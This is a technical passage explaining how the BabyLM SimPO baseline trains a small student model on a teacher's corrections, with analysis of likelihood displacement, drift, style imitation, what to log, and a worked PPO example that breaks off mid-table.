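With rounds, the pairs in round 12 contain the mistakes of a student that has trained on 11 chunks. A single pass would be simpler, with one generation job and one training job, but the student would write all its completions before any training, so they would be random strings. Pretraining the student first would solve this, though every completion would still come from the same stage of training.

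Rounds also have a drawback, because in each one the student makes nine passes over the same 5 million words and then never returns to them. The organisers' plain GPT-2 baseline goes through the whole corpus ten times, so it sees every text again late in training. Charpentier and colleagues report no runs with a different number of rounds, so nobody knows how much this matters.

### The student writes and the teacher revises

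Suppose that one data point in the eighth round comes from a children's story, and that its first 256 tokens end with "The old man put the kettle on the stove and". The student reads these tokens and continues: "sat down by the kettle was very cold, and he go out to see the bread." (A real completion would probably be much longer.)

The student picks each token by nucleus sampling with $p=0.8$, which draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. If five candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, it draws only from the first three. This makes the errors in the rejected responses more typical of the student than two simpler methods would. Always taking the most probable token would often trap a small model in a loop, so the rejected responses would mostly be examples of looping. Drawing from all tokens would fill the rejected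 responses with errors caused by improbable tokens.

The program then sends the context and the completion to the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a prompt that presents the completion as the work of a student of English. It instructs the teacher to write a version that is grammatical, coherent and relevant to the preceding text, with no commentary. The teacher also samples with $p=0.8$. In the example, it returns "sat down by the fire, for he was very cold and wanted his tea."

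If the student's text is incomprehensible, the prompt instructs the teacher to write its own completion. This must happen almost every time in the first round. Even in later rounds, the teacher could write a new passage where a small edit would do, because the prompt ends with "Now produce your own completion of the Partial Text".

The teacher could have scored the completion instead of correcting it. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had the same Llama model rate a student's stories from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and used the sum as the reward for PPO. A sum between 0 and 9 measures how good the whole story was but doesn't identify the words to change, whereas a correction supplies better ones. Scores use hardly any of the allowance for outside text, though. The interactive stage in *Once Upon a Time* needed about 1 million words of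 input, while corrections can take up half of the SimPO student's 100-million-word allowance.

The chosen responses could instead come from the corpus, which already contains the story's real next 256 tokens. This would need no teacher and would keep the student learning from human text. But the author's continuation would usually have little in common with the student's, so each pair would contrast two unrelated passages.

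The SimPO update is more precise when the teacher's correction keeps much of the student's wording. Both endings in the example begin with "sat down by the". The loss raises the probability of these words in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one. Because the preceding text is identical, the two effects nearly cancel when the responses are about equally long. Most of the update then falls on the first difference, "fire" against "kettle", and on the words after it. This advantage disappears if the teacher ignores the student's attempt and writes something new.

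Charpentier and colleagues don't report a run that uses the original continuations as chosen responses. That control would separate the effect of the teacher's corrections from the effect of having any good text to contrast with the student's.

### Seven epochs of imitation, then two of SimPO

The student now trains for seven epochs (passes over the data) on the round's corrected data points, using ordinary next-word prediction. The loss covers the full data point, so the student learns from the first half of the original story as well as from the teacher's ending. Two epochs of SimPO on the pair of endings follow. The loss in these two epochs is

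$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_w)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_w)$ is the next-word prediction loss on the teacher's ending. The organisers follow Meta's report on Llama 3 in adding this term, and they describe it as a regulariser. It penalises a fall in the probability of the teacher's ending, which SimPO alone would allow. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, a similar term preserved more of the model's mathematical ability but cost it points in chat. That is probably a good trade for BabyLM, which mostly tests grammar, knowledge and reading rather than chat.

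The SimPO settings are $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, which give the common $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 0.5. The learning rate is $5\times10^{-5}$, the same as for the plain GPT-2 baseline and 50 times the rate that gave the best Llama-3-Instruct result in the SimPO paper. Higher rates usually work for small models, but anyone who moves the recipe to a larger student should first lower the rate.

An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to imitate the teacher before using the preference loss. An ending the student has just written is bound to be fairly probable under its own weights, with an average log-probability of, say, −1.8 per token, while the teacher's ending is at −3.2. SimPO would give this pair a weight of 0.98, and the gap would have to change by 1.9 per token to reach the target margin. The student could make most of that change by lowering the probability of its own ending,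 without getting any better at writing the teacher's.

After seven epochs of training on the teacher's ending, the average log-probabilities might be −2.0 for the teacher's text and −2.2 for the student's. The weight is then 0.65, and the gap is only 0.3 short of the target. The SimPO loss is 1.04 and the added imitation term contributes 0.40, which is still over a quarter of the total. ORPO would be an alternative that needs no separate imitation stage.

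A disadvantage of this order is that the student has changed a lot by the time SimPO starts, so the pairs with its earlier rejected endings are no longer strictly on-policy. The organisers could have sampled new completions then and had the teacher correct them. But if the corrections are as long as the text they replace, the first set already uses up the limit on outside text.

In seven of the nine training epochs, the model only learns to imitate text half written by Llama. The challenge's results table lists only the full recipe, with no version that stops before SimPO. This baseline's score is therefore weak evidence about SimPO itself.

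### What the student reads

According to the published description, the teacher's text replaces the second half of every data point, so the student never sees the original second half. Charpentier and colleagues state no maximum length for completions. If student and teacher each write about 256 tokens, the student reads 50 million words of the corpus and 50 million words by Llama, which together reach the 100-million-word limit on outside text. Keeping the original second halves as well would have brought the total to 150 million.

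The replacement probably changes the style of the training text. More than half of the corpus is speech or subtitles, and a teacher that corrects grammar is likely to tidy up the fragments and false starts of conversation. The student would therefore see less natural speech than the corpus's composition suggests.

Total word exposure is harder to determine. Charpentier and colleagues define it in the call for papers as input words plus generated tokens, but do not explain how to count a preference pair, which includes the student's own text as input. With completions of 256 tokens, the passes add up as follows.

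| What the student processes | Words per pass, all rounds | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, while generating | 50M | 1 | 50M |
| Its own completions, while generating | 50M | 1 | 50M |
| Context and correction, next-word prediction | 100M | 7 | 700M |
| Context and correction, SimPO | 100M | 2 | 200M |
| **Subtotal** | | | **1,000M** |
| Its own completions again, SimPO | 50M | 2 | 100M |
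| Context again, with the rejected completion | 50M | 2 | 100M |
| **Total** | | | **1,200M** |

The subtotal is exactly the track's limit of 1 billion words. The organisers may have chosen seven and two epochs for this reason, leaving the equivalent of one pass for generation, but they don't say so. The last two rows are included because a typical implementation runs the student on each pair twice, once for the chosen response and once for the rejected one. If these words count, the baseline exceeds the limit by up to a fifth. Counting generated text in tokens, following the call's wording, would add another 30 to 45 million.

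The estimate also depends on how long the corrections are. The student reads each one nine times, so if the teacher's text were 10% shorter, exposure would fall by 45 million words. A team comparing its own system with this baseline at equal exposure should log the words the student actually reads rather than multiply epochs by corpus size.

Mayer Martins and colleagues describe the recipe differently. They say the SimPO baseline trains for seven epochs on the BabyLM corpus itself, then for two epochs that mix next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on how similar the student's completions are to the teacher's. The model card for their own student gives the same description.

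The organisers' version is more credible, because they trained the model and the procedure in their findings report matches the one in their call. It also fits the rules better, since a student trained on the full 100-million-word corpus and then on the teacher's text would exceed the limit on outside words. SimPO doesn't compute a similarity score, but it does make the student's writing more like the teacher's by raising the probability of the teacher's text. This may be what Mayer Martins and colleagues meant.

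### Why the recipe suits a baseline

In their call, the organisers, Charpentier and colleagues, present the SimPO model as a way to explore how corrections in natural language can become part of training. They do not explain why they chose SimPO over DPO or another preference loss, but the recipe suggests several practical reasons.

A correction produces a ranked pair immediately, because the recipe assumes that the teacher's version is better. The planned PPO baseline needed a trained reward model before it could score any utterance. A reward model can also use up part of the student's 100-million-word budget, because the rules in the call count the training data of all auxiliary models except the permitted external ones.

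SimPO also needs only text from the teacher. All the log-probabilities in its loss come from the student, so the ban on showing the student the teacher's output distribution doesn't affect SimPO. The same code would work with a teacher available only through a paid interface, or with a human editor.

DPO would also have satisfied the rule about the teacher's probabilities, but it needs a reference model. The obvious choice, the student before training, makes little sense here because in the first round it is a random network. The organisers would have had to save a new reference in each round, perhaps after the seven supervised epochs, which would have given participants another setting to question or tune. Anyone who runs DPO alongside SimPO on this recipe has to decide which reference to use.

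The teacher and the student never have to be in memory together. The program can generate all of a round's completions, unload the student, have the teacher correct them in one batch, and then train the student without the teacher. If we count two operations per parameter for every token the teacher processes and six for every token in the student's training, correction still takes roughly three times as much compute as training, even though the teacher handles each data point only once. A team that wants to try several losses should save the corrections and reuse them, although they will then be corrections of a different student's mistakes.

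### ContingentChat, a variant for dialogue

*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same idea to conversation. Its system, ContingentChat, is named after contingency, a term in research on child language for prompt and meaningful replies to what the other speaker has just said. Models trained on the BabyLM corpus are poor at this. When asked what it liked to do in summer, the paper's student model answered "What's the matter?" and went on with unrelated lines that read like film subtitles.

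The student is a 125-million-parameter model with the OPT architecture, a design from Meta similar to GPT-2. Unlike the organisers' student, it has already trained on the full 100-million-word corpus before training with the teacher begins. The dialogues come from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone calls between American adults. The program prompts the student with two turns from a call and the label of the next speaker, and the student generates the reply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructed to be concise and coherent and not to copy, then generates a better one. An automatic check removes repetitive teacher replies.

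The remaining pairs go into a preference loss without a supervised stage first. Salhan and colleagues tried CPO and ORPO, which both include an imitation term. They trained in five rounds, each on a separate slice of the data and starting from the previous round's weights.

In a second experiment, they adapted the teacher's language to the learner. They replaced Llama with BlenderBot, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, which wrote five candidate replies for each turn. A separate model estimated each candidate's difficulty on the European CEFR scale for language learners, and the program chose one near the target level. The target rose from A2 (elementary) to C2 (near-native) over the five rounds, and in a separate run it fell.

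| Student | BLiMP | BLiMP Supplement | Average of nine tests | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teacher feedback | 70.5 | 55.2 | 28.5 | 0.425 |
| CPO, Llama teacher | 75.7 | 67.7 | 30.9 | 0.496 |
| ORPO, Llama teacher | 75.0 | 66.2 | 30.8 | 0.459 |
| Rising level, after one round | 76.0 | 67.7 | 31.0 | 0.386 |
| Rising level, after five rounds | 75.2 | 67.2 | 30.7 | 0.465 |
| Falling level, after five rounds | 75.3 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 0.399 |

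BLiMP Supplement is a companion to BLiMP with more questions and dialogue. The nine-test average is low because it mixes percentages with correlations close to zero. The cohesion score combines measures such as vocabulary variety and consistency of verb tense in the student's own replies. All the feedback-trained students in the table were pretrained with a sequence length of 1,024 tokens.

CPO and ORPO are nearly tied on the nine tests. CPO has a clearer lead in cohesion, which Salhan and colleagues attribute to CPO keeping the student closer to the teacher's replies. The evidence for that explanation is thin, since ORPO scored slightly higher in cohesion (0.440 against 0.436) with students pretrained on 2,048-token sequences.

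The apparent gain in grammar is also doubtful. The results table doesn't give the sequence length of the model without feedback, and that model's scores are close to those of the 2,048-token students after CPO or ORPO, which were about 71 on BLiMP and 55 on the Supplement. Students with 4,096-token sequences scored only about 56 on BLiMP with either loss. Sequence length therefore made a far larger difference than the choice of loss, and may also account for much of the five-point rise in the table. In the rising-level run, the BLiMP score peaked after the first round and fell slightly in each later one, which is hard to reconcile with a teacher that steadily improves the student's grammar.

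Human judges rated ten conversations of eight turns between Llama and four of the students. The CPO and ORPO students with 1,024-token sequences both passed on grammar and cohesion but failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. Their sentences connected to one another, but the replies did not answer the other speaker well.

Adapting the teacher's language helped little. The order of difficulty made no difference to the nine-test average, and neither run matched the cohesion of the CPO student with the Llama teacher. Salhan and colleagues suggest that five candidates per turn may have been too few, since the earlier work they followed used 20. But the second experiment also used a smaller and older teacher, so its weaker result may have little to do with difficulty levels. A proper test would keep Llama as the teacher and change only the level of its replies.

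In preliminary trials, Salhan and colleagues found that students trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or became incoherent during this kind of training, even when they did well on the BabyLM tests. This is relevant to the 2026 challenge, where SimPO is also a baseline for students trained on 10 million words. The organisers' recipe may be less prone to these failures because most of its epochs are ordinary next-word prediction. Even so, a student trained on a tenth of the text would probably produce a larger share of incomprehensible completions, and the teacher would more often write its own text instead of correcting the student's.

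## How SimPO training goes wrong and how to detect it

SimPO's loss falls whenever the chosen response's average log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's. This can happen while the student's writing gets worse, so a falling loss is poor evidence that training is going well. Even as the loss falls, the chosen response can lose probability and the student can drift far from its starting model. Poor settings make both more likely. When a teacher writes every chosen response, the student may also learn the teacher's style instead of better English.

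### When the chosen response loses probability

In the earlier example with invented numbers, after the seven imitation epochs the teacher's ending had an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and the student's own had −2.2, for a SimPO loss of 1.04. If further training lowers these averages to −2.6 and −3.6, the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31, but the student becomes less likely to write the teacher's ending. The typical probability of that ending's tokens halves, from 0.14 to 0.07, and a 20-token ending becomes about 160,000 times less probable.

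This can happen even though one term of the gradient raises the probability of the chosen response. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for individual logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and in that formula the update always raises the logit of a chosen token. But a student can't adjust the logit of each token in each context separately. Both responses depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one.

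Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two average log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the averages by

$$\Delta a_w=\eta\beta s_\theta\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta a_l=\eta\beta s_\theta\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The difference between the two changes is $\eta\beta s_\theta\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is positive unless $g_w=g_l$, so the gap grows. But the chosen response's average log-probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. If $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $g_w\cdot g_l=1.5$ and $\|g_l\|^2=4$, the chosen average falls by 0.5 and the rejected one by 2.5, in units of $\eta\beta s_\theta$.

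Several teams had seen such falls in the probability of preferred responses during DPO training before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), including SimPO co-inventor Danqi Chen, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They showed that it can occur even with short responses and little data by training three models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

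Displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as "yes" without the capital, but catastrophic if it goes to responses with the opposite meaning. In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of its own responses as training data. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and refusals in general became less probable.

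Their analysis traces displacement to pairs that look alike inside the model. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, where $h$ is the model's internal representation at each position of a response:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^{w}_k,\;\sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on the gradients. On subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, higher scores went with larger drops in the probability of the chosen responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised that probability.

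Small edits may cause displacement, which matters when a teacher corrects a student's responses. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) treats minimal differences as a known cause. Its pairs differ by a single noun phrase or token, so instead of DPO it uses a loss that separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues, however, found that edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. Both may be right, since few UltraFeedback pairs are likely to be as close as a sentence and its correction. Computing CHES scores on a sample of the teacher's corrections would show whether they risk displacement in a particular student, and takes only one pass over the data.

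Most of these experiments used DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both responses became much less probable on unseen test pairs as well as training pairs. There is less evidence for SimPO, but it suggests the same effect. Meng and colleagues found that increasing the margin $\gamma$ lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses, while output first improved and then degenerated. They also suggest displacement as one explanation for the drop in mathematics performance, since changing one token can make a right answer wrong.

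Displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls below its value at the start of preference training. This drop isn't visible in the gap between the chosen and rejected averages, so the log should show each average separately. The drop alone doesn't show whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic, so someone also has to sample from the student on the same prompts and read the results.

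One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. A BabyLM team would not want to discard 95% of its corrections, because every correction counts against its word budget. It could still use all of them for imitation and skip the pairs with the highest scores only in the SimPO epochs.

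Another remedy is to change the loss. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) add an imitation term for the chosen response and a penalty that grows when a token of the rejected response becomes very improbable. Their comparison term drops to zero once the chosen response leads by a fixed amount, whereas SimPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows. They report better scores than DPO and SimPO with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. But they ran SimPO with only one margin and one learning rate, so the result is little evidence that SLIME would beat a well-tuned SimPO.

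### Drift from the starting model

Unlike DPO, SimPO does not measure responses against a reference model. Meng and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one if the learning rate is small and the preference data cover many subjects, because large pretrained models forget slowly. In their Mistral-Base runs, the KL divergence from the starting model did stay fairly small. But they warn that, in principle, a model trained with SimPO could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

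Çağatan and Akgün examined this question through their derivation of SimPO from an entropy bonus. The division by length, which they add afterwards, can be brought closer to the theory. If we divide the entropy bonus itself by the response's length, so that the objective is the expected value of $r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$, then at the optimum

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\big(a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big)+\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

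where $a$ is the average log-probability. The first part is SimPO's reward difference. The second is −0.2 for responses of 10 and 5 tokens with $\beta=2$, and practically zero for responses of 250 tokens. The margin still has no derivation.

If SimPO is the offline form of this objective, the objective can also be trained online, with fresh samples and a reward model. Çağatan and Akgün did this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. One set of runs subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, and the other added the length-normalised entropy bonus. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries against reference summaries.

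With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With the entropy bonus, every model over-optimised at that rate, meaning that its measured reward kept improving while its summaries got worse. The 1B and 6.9B models trained stably at $10^{-7}$. The 1B model also beat its starting point at that rate, but did equally well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8B model failed with all six bonus sizes, even at $5\times10^{-8}$.

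The KL penalty grows as the student drifts from the reference model and pulls it back, but the entropy bonus grows as the student's responses become less probable under its own distribution, so drift can raise the total reward. In the runs with the bonus, the KL divergence between successive versions of the student kept increasing. Tightening the limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent this in the 2.8B model. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus, the 1B model became stable at $10^{-6}$ with suitable coefficients, which suggests that the bonus contributed to the failure, but the 2.8B model still did not improve reliably.

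These results don't show that offline SimPO must fail. The online student was trained to raise a learned reward model's score on text it had just produced, while a SimPO student trains on fixed pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that fixed data and the target margin partly substitute for the reference model. They support this by showing that the reference model's contribution to DPO's loss stayed within a narrow range in a 1B run, so a constant could replace much of it. All their runs used one random seed, one task and one model family, and the odd behaviour of the 2.8B model might be partly chance.

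Their offline test of SimPO itself on the 1B model is more relevant to a baseline. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is known to work for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, with extreme falls in log-probability, and larger margins made the over-optimisation worse. At $2\times10^{-7}$ it worked well. Dropping the reference model seems to narrow the range of usable learning rates, at least for a small model on an easy task.

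The BabyLM recipe lies between the two cases, because its pairs are fixed within a round but the student writes new rejected responses for the next round. It has no reward model to exploit, and if the student starts to write nonsense, that is corrected in the next round. I expect this to limit drift, but the published results include no test of it.

Drift appears in the logs as a KL divergence from the starting model that keeps climbing at a steady or rising rate. In the well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the divergence grew at first and then levelled off. The first thing to try is a lower learning rate, followed by fewer SimPO epochs. If neither helps, switching to DPO restores the reference model as an anchor.

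### What an imitation term fixes and what it costs

The BabyLM recipe adds 0.2 times the next-word prediction loss on the teacher's ending. In the example above, this raises the total loss from 1.04 to 1.44 before the SimPO epochs. Afterwards, with averages of −2.6 and −3.6, the total is 0.83. The student could have reached the same gap with averages of −2.0 and −3.0, for a total of 0.71. The added term therefore makes the loss lower when the teacher's ending keeps its probability, but the total can still fall while that ending becomes less probable.

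The imitation term adds $0.2\,\eta\|g_w\|^2$ to the change in the chosen average. With the gradient values used earlier, that average still falls while the pair's weight $s_\theta$ is above 0.2, or until the gap reaches about 1.2, more than twice the target of 0.5. After that, the imitation term outweighs the SimPO term and the average recovers. A larger coefficient on the imitation term would start the recovery at a smaller gap.

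The imitation term also limits drift, because the student must keep predicting the chosen responses. But it keeps the student close to the dataset rather than the starting model, so it does little to prevent drift on prompts unlike those in the data. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) adds a similar term because models trained with SimPO alone sometimes didn't follow the instructions in their prompts. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, an imitation term stopped the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals further.

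The extra computation is negligible, since SimPO already needs the log-probabilities of the chosen response, but there is a drawback in what the student learns. When Meng and colleagues gave up some chat performance for better mathematics in this way, their Llama-3-Instruct model also lost about 3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

### Sensitivity to β, γ and the learning rate

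Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, though some of their own best values fell outside these ranges. They searched learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$.

| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
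| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| BabyLM baseline | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a target gap $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.3, a pair that has reached a gap of 0.6 still has a weight of 0.35 if $\beta$ is 2, but only 0.05 if $\beta$ is 10. This fits the finding that a larger $\beta$ kept the student closer to its starting point. In Mistral-Base, however, a smaller $\beta$ gave a higher win rate despite the larger KL divergence.

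The learning rate can have a sharp threshold, and a rate that is safe for one model may harm another. Llama-3-Instruct lost much of its mathematical ability at $10^{-6}$, but at half that rate it lost only 1.5 points and still scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Gemma 2 9B showed no such threshold between $6\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, where its AlpacaEval 2 score stayed within 1.4 points and its mathematics score within 1 point.

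The BabyLM learning rate is 250 times the rate that worked for SimPO on the 1B Pythia model. The two cases differ a great deal, since the BabyLM student is an eighth of the size, starts from random weights and trains with the imitation term. Even so, it would be easy to try a lower rate for the two SimPO epochs than for the seven imitation epochs.

A fixed margin also suits some corrections badly. A complete rewrite can reach it easily, but a small edit to a long ending may not. Suppose the student's ending has 200 tokens and the teacher changes one word. Even if the student learns to make the right word 22,000 times more probable than the wrong one, the two endings' average log-probabilities per token differ by only 0.05. The pair's weight falls only from 0.73 to 0.71, so SimPO keeps training on the pair almost as strongly as before, even though the student has already learned the correction.

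Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, object to SimPO's fixed margin for a related reason. In their recommender models, rejected items that resemble the chosen one are more likely to be items the user would like, so they use a smaller margin when they are less sure that an item is a bad match. They report a 13% improvement in recommendations, but that figure also includes the effect of sharing rejected items between users. For teacher corrections, one could scale the margin by the share of tokens the teacher changed.

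### Learning the teacher's style

In the BabyLM recipe, Llama writes every chosen response and the student writes every rejected one, so any feature that distinguishes Llama's text from the student's predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality. For example, Llama may use certain openings more often, use more commas, or always finish its sentences. The student can lower the loss by making these features more probable, without learning subject-verb agreement.

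The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's likelihood when the response wins more often than the model's scores imply. A teacher's rewrite wins every comparison, and no finite score implies a winning probability of 100%, so in this idealised analysis training never stops pushing the model towards the teacher's text. The Instruct experiments of Meng and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, so authorship could not reveal which one was preferred.

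Asking the teacher for minimal edits removes most differences of style but creates the similar pairs that may cause displacement. Complete rewrites make the pairs more distinct but leave more style for the student to copy. A third option is to sample two completions from the student and have the teacher choose between them. Both then come from the same model, but both may be poor, and the training data no longer includes the teacher's better wording.

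One warning sign is that the student soon ranks nearly all held-out teacher-student pairs correctly while its BLiMP score stays flat. Both sentences in a BLiMP minimal pair have the same style, so the student can't use style to tell them apart. A more direct test uses pairs in which Llama wrote both sides and then inserted a grammatical error into one. If the student ranks the teacher-student pairs far more accurately than these, it has probably learned to recognize the author more than the grammar. Before training, one can also fit a simple classifier to surface features such as length and punctuation. If the classifier picks out the chosen response almost every time, the student could learn to do so from the same features.

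### What to log

The measurements should use pairs that the student never trains on, because nine passes over the same corrections will make the training pairs look better than new ones. A few hundred pairs set aside from each round are enough to plot the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The first measurement should come after the imitation epochs, just before SimPO begins, because the large gains from imitation would otherwise hide any fall that SimPO causes.

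The same checkpoint is a sensible starting point for the KL divergence, since the student at the start of the first round is a random network. The divergence can be estimated by sampling completions from the current student, scoring them under both the student and the checkpoint, and averaging the difference in log-probability. The checkpoint needs to be in memory only during these checks, so SimPO keeps its memory advantage during training. Meng and colleagues measured divergence on held-out chosen responses, which needs no sampling but can miss drift in the text the student generates.

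**Response length** is easy to record but can mislead. When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by length, Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct both got worse, but on AlpacaEval 2 Mistral-Base's responses became about 26% longer while Mistral-Instruct's became slightly shorter. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was more informative. On held-out responses, it was 0.34 with SimPO, 0.59 with DPO and 0.82 with SimPO without the division by length. A rise in this correlation during training suggests that the student is learning to favour long text.

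The original second halves of the data points are convenient for measuring **held-out loss**, because the recipe replaces them and the student never trains on them. They continue the same passages as the teacher's endings, but people wrote them. If the SimPO epochs lower the next-word loss on held-out teacher endings and raise it on the human ones, the student is moving towards Llama's style at the expense of the language in the corpus.

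## Running reinforcement learning with a reward model, step by step

SimPO needs a better response to train on, such as a teacher's correction, while PPO needs only a number for each response. In the PPO baseline that the BabyLM organisers announced for 2025, that number was to come from a reward model, which researchers have to fit before PPO can start.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Researchers replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. If the labels are preference pairs, the model scores both responses, and researchers train it to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. With scores of 1.2 for the chosen response and 0.8 for the rejected one, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 60%, and the loss is 0.51. If training widens the gap between the scores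 to 1.5, the probability rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20.

Yes/no labels need no pairs. Let $z$ be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and let $p_\phi(y)$ be the network's output, a number between 0 and 1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\log p_\phi(y)+(1-z)\log(1-p_\phi(y))\big]$$

The squared error $(p_\phi(y)-z)^2$ also works and can handle labels between 0 and 1. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) used it for reward models that predict how a caregiver will react to a child's utterance. Both losses are lowest when the output equals the average label. If "more juice" occurs ten times in the transcripts and the caregiver asks "what?" after one of them, the output that minimizes either loss is 0.9.

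These scores have a fixed scale, which helps when we add rules by hand. If a model's outputs range from 0 to 1, a penalty of −1 is lower than any score it can give. A reward model fitted to pairs has no natural zero, so it could give a good response a score of −1.

When an outcome is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of the reward model's fit. If caregivers ask for clarification after 5% of utterances, a model that always predicts "no request" is 95% accurate but useless as a reward. A better measure is how often the model scores a randomly chosen good case higher than a randomly chosen bad one. For preference pairs, the corresponding measure is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly.

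### One PPO update

Suppose the student samples the utterance "want more juice" followed by an end marker, and the reward model scores it 0.7. Most implementations apply a KL penalty at each token, equal to $\beta$ times the difference between the student's and the reference model's log-probabilities, and add the reward model's score at the last token.

PPO then has to decide whether 0.7 is a good result. For this it uses a value network, which predicts the remaining reward from the text so far. The advantage of a token is an estimate of how much better things went after it than the value network had predicted. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ after the penalty and $V_t$ is the prediction just before that token, then

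$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\lambda A_{t+1}$$

After the last token, both $V$ and $A$ are zero. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much credit a token gets for what happens later. With invented predictions, $\beta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the example gives:

| Token | Student minus reference log-probability | KL cost | Value before the token | $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
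| want | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| more | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| juice | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| end marker | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Starting with "want" and no subject lowered the expected reward, so $\delta_t$ is negative there. But the full utterance scored higher than predicted, and with $\lambda$ close to 1 this outweighs the bad start, so PPO will make "want" a little more likely as an opening. With $\lambda=0$, PPO would make "want" less likely, but the student would then depend entirely on the value network's predictions being accurate.

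The update itself compares the student's current probability for each token with its probability at the time of sampling:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Training maximises $\mathcal{J}$, usually with $\epsilon=0.2$ and several gradient steps on each batch. At the first step every ratio is 1. Later the limits start to matter, as they do here for a token whose probability was 0.10 when the student sampled it:

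| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Objective | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.11 | PPO still raises the probability |
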